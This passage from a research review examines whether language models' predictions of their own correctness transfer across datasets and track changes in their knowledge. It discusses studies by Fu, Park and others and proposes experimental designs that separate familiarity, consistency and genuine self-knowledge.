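Fu and colleagues tested whether a model's "yes" or "no" judgments of its own correctness transfer to new datasets. They used the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned TriviaQA answers by their gentler method and then received judgment training, and tested it on three other datasets without further training. Natural Questions and WebQuestions consist of short-answer factual questions. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and the researchers counted every answer to an unanswerable question as wrong.

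The study also tested EliCal, an earlier add-on for estimating a model's confidence, on the original model and the model that had learned the new answers.

| Model and source of J | SelfAware | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.768 | 0.665 | 0.597 |
| Original model with EliCal | 0.702 | 0.735 | 0.636 |
| After ordinary knowledge fine-tuning | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.519 |
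| After the gentler lesson, with EliCal | 0.590 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| After the gentler lesson and judgment training | 0.810 | 0.733 | 0.644 |

Judgment training on TriviaQA raised AUROC above the original model's by 0.042, 0.068 and 0.047 on the other datasets. The full procedure raised it by 0.121 on held-out TriviaQA questions, so the gains on the other datasets were between about a third and just over half as large.

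SelfAware has the highest AUROC but is the weakest evidence of self-knowledge, because any careful reader can recognise many of its unanswerable questions. The original model already scored 0.768 on it. Judgment training changed the model's cut-off for "yes" more than its ranking of the questions. After training, it output "yes" for 76.5% of the questions it got right, up from 38.8%, but also for 29.9% of those it got wrong, up from 10.2%.

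EliCal's results suggest that a change in the model's knowledge can harm self-assessment more than a change of dataset. On Natural Questions, EliCal did as well with the original model as the new judgment training did with the updated one. After the gentler lesson, EliCal's AUROC fell from 0.735 to 0.579, though the model's accuracy hardly changed. EliCal's training may have covered questions like these, so its result with the original model isn't clear evidence of transfer.

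A low AUROC on another dataset may mean that correctness is hard to predict on that dataset, rather than that transfer has failed. Natural Questions may be an example. The gain on it was 0.068 after training on TriviaQA, larger than the 0.018 that Fu and colleagues got by training on Natural Questions itself, though the two tests used different selections of questions.

Park and colleagues ran similar tests on the models they had trained on TriviaQA with an evolution strategy. The table shows d′ before and after that training. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, and many of the questions require reasoning.

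| Test questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.30 → 1.12 | 0.27 → 1.17 | 0.73 → 0.99 |
| NQ Open | 0.19 → 0.79 | 0.34 → 0.84 | 0.53 → 0.68 |
| WebQuestions | 0.39 → 0.66 | 0.19 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.08 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.39 | 0.19 → 0.53 |

Averaged over the three models, d′ rose by 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.66 on FreebaseQA, 0.42 on NQ Open, 0.28 on WebQuestions and 0.21 on ARC-Challenge. FreebaseQA is probably very similar to TriviaQA, since each original model's accuracy on the two differed by less than 1.3 percentage points. On the other three datasets, the gain was between about a third and 70% of the gain on TriviaQA.

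The smallest gain came on the science questions, which differ from TriviaQA in subject, format and how much reasoning they need. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Park and colleagues point out that someone facing a reasoning problem may not know whether they can solve it until they try, so a weaker result there is not necessarily a failure of self-knowledge.

Except for ARC-Challenge, these datasets all contain short factual questions, mostly about people, places and works. A rule such as "obscure people are hard" would work on all of them, so they are a mild test of Binder and colleagues' argument, which requires very different questions.

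The cut-off between "yes" and "no" transferred less well than the ranking. The published figures imply that, after training, Qwen2.5-3B output "yes" for about 31% of the TriviaQA questions it got wrong, 40% of those on NQ Open and 58% of those on WebQuestions. On NQ Open, agreement between its self-predictions and its results fell from 83% to 62% with training, even though d′ more than doubled. The untrained model had output "no" for almost every question, which produces high agreement when accuracy is only 12%.

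### Other languages and other tasks

Park and colleagues also tested the models in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, after training them only in English. d′ rose for both the 1.5B and the 3B model in all three languages. For the 1.5B model, it rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. These gains are far smaller than the model's gain of 0.73 on TriviaQA.

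The smaller model answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly in every language, so the results depend on few right answers. Its replies in Chinese were also nearly useless in practice, because the figures imply that it said "yes" to at least 91% of the questions it got wrong. In Korean, it said "no" to most questions.

Another test kept the same subject but changed the task. The researchers asked the model TriviaQA questions and told it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, an instruction that had not been part of its training. They then measured the share of questions on which three things agreed: whether the model's ordinary answer was right, whether it had predicted "yes", and whether it now chose to answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, this share rose from 29% to 60%.

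The shares for the 1.5B and 7B models also rose, to 46% and 55%, but remained below what a constant response would have scored. The 7B model answered 61% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "yes" and always answering would have produced 61% agreement. For the 1.5B model, always predicting "no" and always refusing would have produced 58%.

Training a model to refuse does not reliably improve its self-predictions. Park and colleagues applied R-Tuning, which teaches models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, to the 1.5B base model. This raised the model's score on the measure R-Tuning was designed for from 15% to 93%, but lowered d′ from 0.44 to −0.24. After training, the model was more likely to answer "yes" on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

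*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.1-8B between two tasks: choosing whether to answer a question or delegate it, and stating confidence. Training on the first task improved performance on the second, although the training labels gave only the choice to answer or delegate. Changing certain directions in the model's hidden states altered its stated confidence but left the accuracy of its answers largely intact.

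The confidence task was scored by how well the model's reports matched its uncertainty over the options when it answered separately. This is close to what Yax and colleagues call consistency. The experiment is therefore evidence that a consistency signal can transfer from one task to another, but it doesn't show that the model could recognise its confident errors.

There is less evidence on stronger models. Park and colleagues tested three commercial models, but only on TriviaQA. OpenAI's GPT 5.2, since superseded, had a d′ of 0.94, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results on one dataset cannot show whether these self-predictions remain accurate in other subjects. Choosing a subject that is new to such a model would also be hard, since its developer may have trained it on questions from nearly every field.

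### Why the same signal works less well elsewhere

Self-assessment usually gets worse in a new subject, and part of the decline may occur even if the model reads its own state equally well. In a hypothetical example, a model's J exactly equals its answer consistency, and the model answers 100 four-option questions in each of two subjects. When its answer is settled, it gives one option a probability of 0.97, so J is 0.88. When it guesses, it gives all four options equal probability, so J is 0.

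| | First subject | Second subject |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on the right option | 60 | 30 |
| Settled on a wrong option | 20 | 50 |
| Guesses (a quarter of them right) | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 35% |
| Mean J | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.54 |

J follows consistency perfectly in both subjects, and its average doesn't change. But in the second subject, most of the settled answers are wrong, so AUROC falls almost to chance and the model becomes badly overconfident. To improve, the model would have to learn which of its settled answers are wrong, and more practice at detecting consistency would not teach it that. In Yax and colleagues' experiments, models learned this only for questions close to those they had trained on.

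## What successful tracking would rule out

Testing a model in a new subject changes the wording of the questions, so its success or failure there can have several causes. An intervention changes the model and keeps the questions. If J then follows correctness, it seems that J can't have come from the wording. The argument has three premises:

1. The text of each question is the same before and after the intervention.
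2. A fixed rule that turns text into a prediction gives the same J whenever it receives the same text.
3. After the intervention, J moved with correctness on the altered questions and did not move on the matched controls.

It follows that J does not come from a fixed rule applied to the text.

### A rule that changes with training

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is modest. A change in J on a single question would be enough to rule out a fixed rule, and few people would expect the rule to stay fixed, because training changes the weights that turn text into a prediction. After ordinary fine-tuning, Fu and colleagues' model said "yes" to nearly every question. J had changed a lot, but the new rule could still have ignored what the model knew.

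The matched controls account for a change in the model's rule for rating questions. If researchers randomly choose which questions to teach, a new rule that rates all history questions as easy will raise J about equally on the taught and control questions, leaving D(J) near zero. D(J) can be large only if the new rule distinguishes individual taught questions from the controls, which requires the teaching to have left some trace of those questions in the weights.

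Success on a randomised test would therefore rule out a J based only on general surface features, even if training had changed how the model used them. It would not show whether training had left the model with a stored answer or only a record of having seen the question.

If researchers don't randomly assign which questions to alter, they need to check that a question's text doesn't reveal whether it was altered. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before any processing, did as well or better, so the models could have succeeded without introspection. When the researchers made one set of labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the most common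 label. In a tracking experiment, researchers could train a classifier to tell altered questions from controls by their text. If it beat chance on questions it hadn't seen, the sets would not be properly matched.

### Tracking and calibration

The term "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) what makes a true belief count as knowledge. Two of his requirements are that the person would not hold the belief if it were false, now called the sensitivity condition, and that the person would still hold it in slightly different circumstances where it was true. These requirements describe well what a test of change adds to a test of calibration, though many philosophers reject them as a definition of knowledge.

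A predictor that uses only a question's topic and the fame of its subject can be perfectly calibrated without being sensitive. If it gives a J of 0.9 to every geography question about a famous name, it would still give 0.9 to one whose answer the model had never learned. Calibration compares J with accuracy across many questions on one model, while sensitivity is about how J for a single question differs between two states of the model. Intervening on the model creates the second state, so researchers can measure J there instead of guessing it.

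Wang and colleagues' reused confidence scores did well on the full set of questions but no better than chance on those where the model's knowledge had changed, so a test without this comparison can be misleading.

Nozick also saw that the condition has to hold fixed the person's method of forming the belief. In one example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well to spare her worry, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because if he had been ill, she would not have believed he was well by looking at him.

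Training can change how a model judges whether it will answer correctly. It might judge by a question's wording before a lesson and by recognising the question afterwards. J would then rise on the taught questions, but this would not show that the original J was sensitive to what the model knew. Researchers can reduce this problem by freezing the weights that produce the judgment, as Fu and colleagues did in one version of their repeated lessons, or by editing a few facts instead of fine-tuning the whole model.

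### Familiarity created by teaching

Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity as an explanation by using invented facts. The original model could not have been familiar with these facts, but during training it saw each taught question with its answer ten times and never saw the untaught questions. The questions it learned to answer were therefore exactly the ones that had become familiar.

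The training included no self-prediction prompts about these facts, but it made the text of the questions familiar, and a self-prediction prompt contains that text. A model that output "yes" more often for familiar questions would produce the same rise in d′. The self-assessment training on TriviaQA would not have discouraged this, since the model is probably more likely to be able to answer the familiar questions there. Reder and Ritter's participants made a similar mistake when they chose to retrieve answers to familiar-looking sums they had never solved.

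In a comparable case, an earlier experiment added a concept to a model's hidden states on some trials and asked the model whether anyone had interfered with them. The model's state was unusual on exactly the trials when the correct reply was "yes", so the model could have been detecting either the interference or just something unusual. Singh and colleagues separated these explanations by adding trials on which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported interference on these trials too, which suggests that they had detected something unusual rather than a change to their hidden states. A tracking experiment needs a similar third group, consisting of familiar questions that the model can't answer.

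The simplest way to create this group is to repeat questions without their answers. Training a model on questions alone might teach it that such questions go unanswered, so a researcher could pair each one with an unrelated task, such as translating it into French. The model would see these questions as often as the taught ones. Familiarity with the wording could explain an equal rise in J on both groups, but not a rise only on the questions taught with answers.

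Another design teaches the fact through documents that never contain the question. For example, a model could be trained on several articles that mention David Soul's home city and first be given the question in the test. This training would also make his name more familiar, so the control documents should mention similar people just as often but omit their home cities. FictionalQA's documents would suit this design, but Park and colleagues used only the question-answer pairs.

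*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) comes fairly close to this design. The researchers fine-tuned models on diary entries by fictitious people, with each entry as a separate document and a random number of entries per person, then asked the models to recall everything they knew about a diarist. Given sufficient scale, all the models they tested recalled about the right amount.

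The number of entries was random, so the models could not have inferred it from a diarist's name. But diarists with more entries also became more familiar to the models. The models did not have to predict anything before recalling the entries, and may have continued until they found nothing more. So the experiment shows that how much a model learned from separate documents can affect when it stops recalling entries, but it does not show whether J would change.

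### Consistent answers that are false

Even if a document experiment ruled out familiarity, consistency could still explain the result, because a model that has learned a fact gives the same answer each time. To separate consistency from truth, researchers can teach the model some true answers and some false ones, and check that it gives both equally consistently. If J rises by the same amount for both, J tracks whether the model has a settled answer. If J rises only for the true answers, the model must be using something besides consistency that counts against the false ones.

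A fair version of this test would use real facts about which the model has related knowledge that training leaves in place. For example, a model taught that David Soul comes from Denver might still associate him with Chicago in other contexts. With invented facts, nothing else the model knows could reveal an error, such as learning that a fictional mayor comes from "Belford" when the answer in the researcher's key is "Arden".

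The true and false lessons should also be written in the same style. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original model to rate their training documents, it rated most as highly synthetic. If true facts came from real articles and false ones from synthetic documents, J might differ because the model recognised the type of source. The model would still be using internal information, but the difference would not be evidence that it had checked the answer.

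Earlier studies cited by Ashuach and colleagues suggest opposite answers to whether J would rise for false answers too. Chi and colleagues (2025) found that when models err by retrieving incorrect knowledge, their internal states can't be distinguished from those behind correct answers. This suggests that J would rise. Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that a model can encode the correct answer internally even while giving a wrong one. J could then stay low if the model's judgment used that information.

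### Removing one answer

Teaching a model an answer raises familiarity, consistency and usually correctness together, but removing an answer can lower correctness while leaving familiarity mostly intact. If a model loses David Soul's home city but keeps its other knowledge about him, its predicted correctness (J) should fall if J depends on the answer and hardly change if J depends on familiarity.

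For this test, the removal method should scatter the model's answers to the question while leaving its answers to other questions about the same person correct. RMU disrupts the model's processing of a whole topic, so it may also make the name less recognisable. In an example from *Unlearners Can Lie*, an RMU model invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because of heart risks. Other methods replace the forgotten fact with a plausible alternative, so J might stay high because the model consistently gives the same false answer.

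Removal also helps with the problem that a model might say "yes" to certain questions or a certain topic only because it has learned that it recently trained on them. If researchers taught one whole topic and used another as the control, a rule based on topic would look like tracking. Splitting each topic at random between taught and control questions prevents this, but the model could still recognise the individual questions it had trained on.

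Researchers could edit some answers from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, using the same method and amount of training. If the model only recognised which questions had been edited recently, J would move in the same direction for both groups. If J followed correctness, it would rise for the corrected answers and fall for the others. The new wrong answers to each question should vary, because otherwise the model would become less correct while still answering consistently.

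### An outside model with the same lessons

Another test is to give a second model the same training data and ask it to predict the first model's correctness. If the second model predicts as well as the first, the first model's predictions may depend on knowing what the training data covered. If the first model predicts better, it probably has information that the data alone don't provide.

The most useful questions are those where the same lesson taught the answer to only one of the two models. If both models learned David Soul's home city, the second could predict the first's success by checking whether it knew the answer itself. That shortcut would fail if only the first model had learned it. As with Ashuach and colleagues' disagreement test, a third model would make the comparison fairer.

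Several recent studies compared models trained to predict themselves with outside models trained on the same data, although the models predicted behaviour rather than correctness. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on claims about their own behaviour and, separately, on claims about the other model's. The outside model did as well as the self-trained one in both cases. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself, and suggests that success depends at least as much on general ability.

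Other studies did find an advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to predict how an output would change if researchers replaced some hidden states or removed part of the input. Each model predicted its own results better than other models did. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an observer on top of an existing assistant, with access to the assistant's weights. The observer outperformed external models trained on the same data. According to the paper, however, the observer may only be learning to model the assistant's behaviour, so its success doesn't show that it can report internal states that the outputs don't reveal.

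The results may differ because predicting the effect of replacing hidden states is hard without information about those states, whereas any capable reader may be able to predict the effect of changing a prompt. Correctness on factual questions probably falls between these two cases, since models largely find the same questions hard but differ in which facts they have learned. Blandfort and Pawar dealt with a similar overlap by training models to predict how far they differed from the average of other models. The same approach could work for J. If other models answer a question correctly 60% of the time and this model does so 80%, the target would be +20 points, and knowing that the question is easy would not be enough to predict it.

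*Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests another possibility, that a model has memorised the predictions it was trained to give. It scores a changed model's explanations of its behaviour against both the original model's behaviour and the changed model's own. It reports that the explanations follow the change even though those used in training stay fixed. Memorised explanations would still have described the original model. This is good evidence that self-descriptions can follow a change in behaviour, but behaviour can change without becoming more or less correct.

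None of these studies measured J after repeating questions without answers, teaching facts only through documents, or teaching equally consistent true and false answers.

### Predictions for each design

The table shows how J should change relative to matched controls. The "own answer" column assumes that the model checks its answer against other things it knows. If the model only reports the answer's probability, the predictions in the consistency column apply instead. In the last row, a second model receives the same lessons and predicts the first model's correctness.

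| Design | Correctness | Own answer | Wording | Familiarity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the question with its true answer | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Repeat the question without its answer | No change | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Teach the fact in documents, with names equally familiar in the control set | Rises | Rises | No change | No change | Rises |
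| Teach a consistent false answer | Stays at 0 | Stays low if the model can detect the error | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Remove the answer but keep the person familiar | Falls | Falls | No change | Hardly changes | Falls |
| Give an outside model the same lessons | Rises | First model predicts better | Models tie | Models nearly tie | First model predicts better |

The ordinary teaching experiment, in the first row, separates wording from the other explanations but can't distinguish among the others. Only the false-answer design distinguishes a model that checks its answer from one that relies on consistency.

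In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher asks a model 400 questions about little-known real people. The model gets all of them wrong, with scattered answers and a mean J of 0.20. The researcher randomly divides the questions into four groups of 100, gives the model a different lesson for each group, and measures J again.

| Lesson | Accuracy afterwards | Mean J afterwards | Rise in J above the untouched group |
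|---|---|---|---|
| Question with true answer | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.45 |
| Question with false answer | 0 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Question without answer | 0 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

Most of the rise in J seems to have come from having a settled answer, whether or not it was true. Repeating the question raised J by 0.05, adding a false answer raised it by another 0.35, and making the answer true added only 0.05 more. If the researcher had compared only the true-answer and untouched groups, they would have found a D(J) of +0.45 and a D(Y) of +0.90, and might have concluded that J had followed half of the gain in knowledge.

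The experiment would also be too small to establish the last difference, which is 0.05. If J has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 0.3 × √(2/100), or about 0.04. The researcher would need about 290 questions per group for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

### When J fails to track

A J based only on wording would not track changes in knowledge, but J could also fail to track them for other reasons. As in the teaching experiments, J may have had little room to rise, or the lesson may have damaged the model's ability to use what it knows. The cue that J relies on may also have become less useful. After Fu and colleagues' main run of ordinary fine-tuning, three measures of how consistently the model answered had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.57 on held-out questions, so a J that followed consistency perfectly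 would have done no better.

A model can also contain information about its accuracy that its self-predictions don't reflect. Miao and Ungar used a probe to estimate a model's accuracy from its hidden states, then adjusted those states so that the model's stated confidence matched the estimate. This made the stated confidence much better calibrated.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue that fine-tuning causes the same kind of failure. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it admitted ignorance much less often. Only 60 steps of further training restored much of its earlier behaviour, which suggested to them that the model could still tell what it knew and had lost only the ability to express it. Probes they trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions also still worked well on the fine-tuned model.

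The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the questions came from FalseQA, which tests whether models notice false premises. A question about why fish have wings is unanswerable for every model, whatever it has been taught. The probes may therefore have detected nonsensical questions, which a rule based on wording could also do. The same probe works before and after fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that it would detect newly learned facts. A test of that would need labels that change with the model's knowledge.

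Shi and colleagues also returned selected neurons to their original values and adjusted them to work with the rest of the fine-tuned network. On questions about things that don't exist, the gap between the model's refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 13.8 to 35.8 percentage points. Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, at 30.3% compared with 30.65%. A similar tracking experiment could teach a model a random half of a set of facts, restore the neurons involved in reporting, and test whether J rises more on the taught half. If it did, the model would have had the relevant information all along but failed to report it.

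Recovery after judgment fine-tuning is further evidence that the information can survive. Fu and colleagues compared seven models that learned new answers before judgment fine-tuning with the same models given only judgment fine-tuning. Five had higher AUROCs when they learned new answers first, and the other two were at most 0.007 lower. In a second set of runs, all six Qwen models did worse after learning new answers first, by 0.008 to 0.038. Learning new answers therefore removed little, if any, of the information that judgment fine-tuning needed.

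Judgment training supplies thousands of new labels showing which questions the current model gets right, and the model could use them to learn a new rule based on wording. Seo and colleagues' question-only predictor scored not far below some of the recovered AUROCs. The recovery was also measured on held-out questions, which a model can rank well without detecting which facts the lesson added. And because AUROC rose above its level before the lesson, judgment training must have done more than restore a lost ability.

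Park and colleagues' experiment avoided the problem of labels by using only other questions for judgment training. A stronger version would also make the untaught questions familiar by repeating them without their answers. If J still rose more on the taught half, the model must have had information about its new answers that it did not use before the judgment training.
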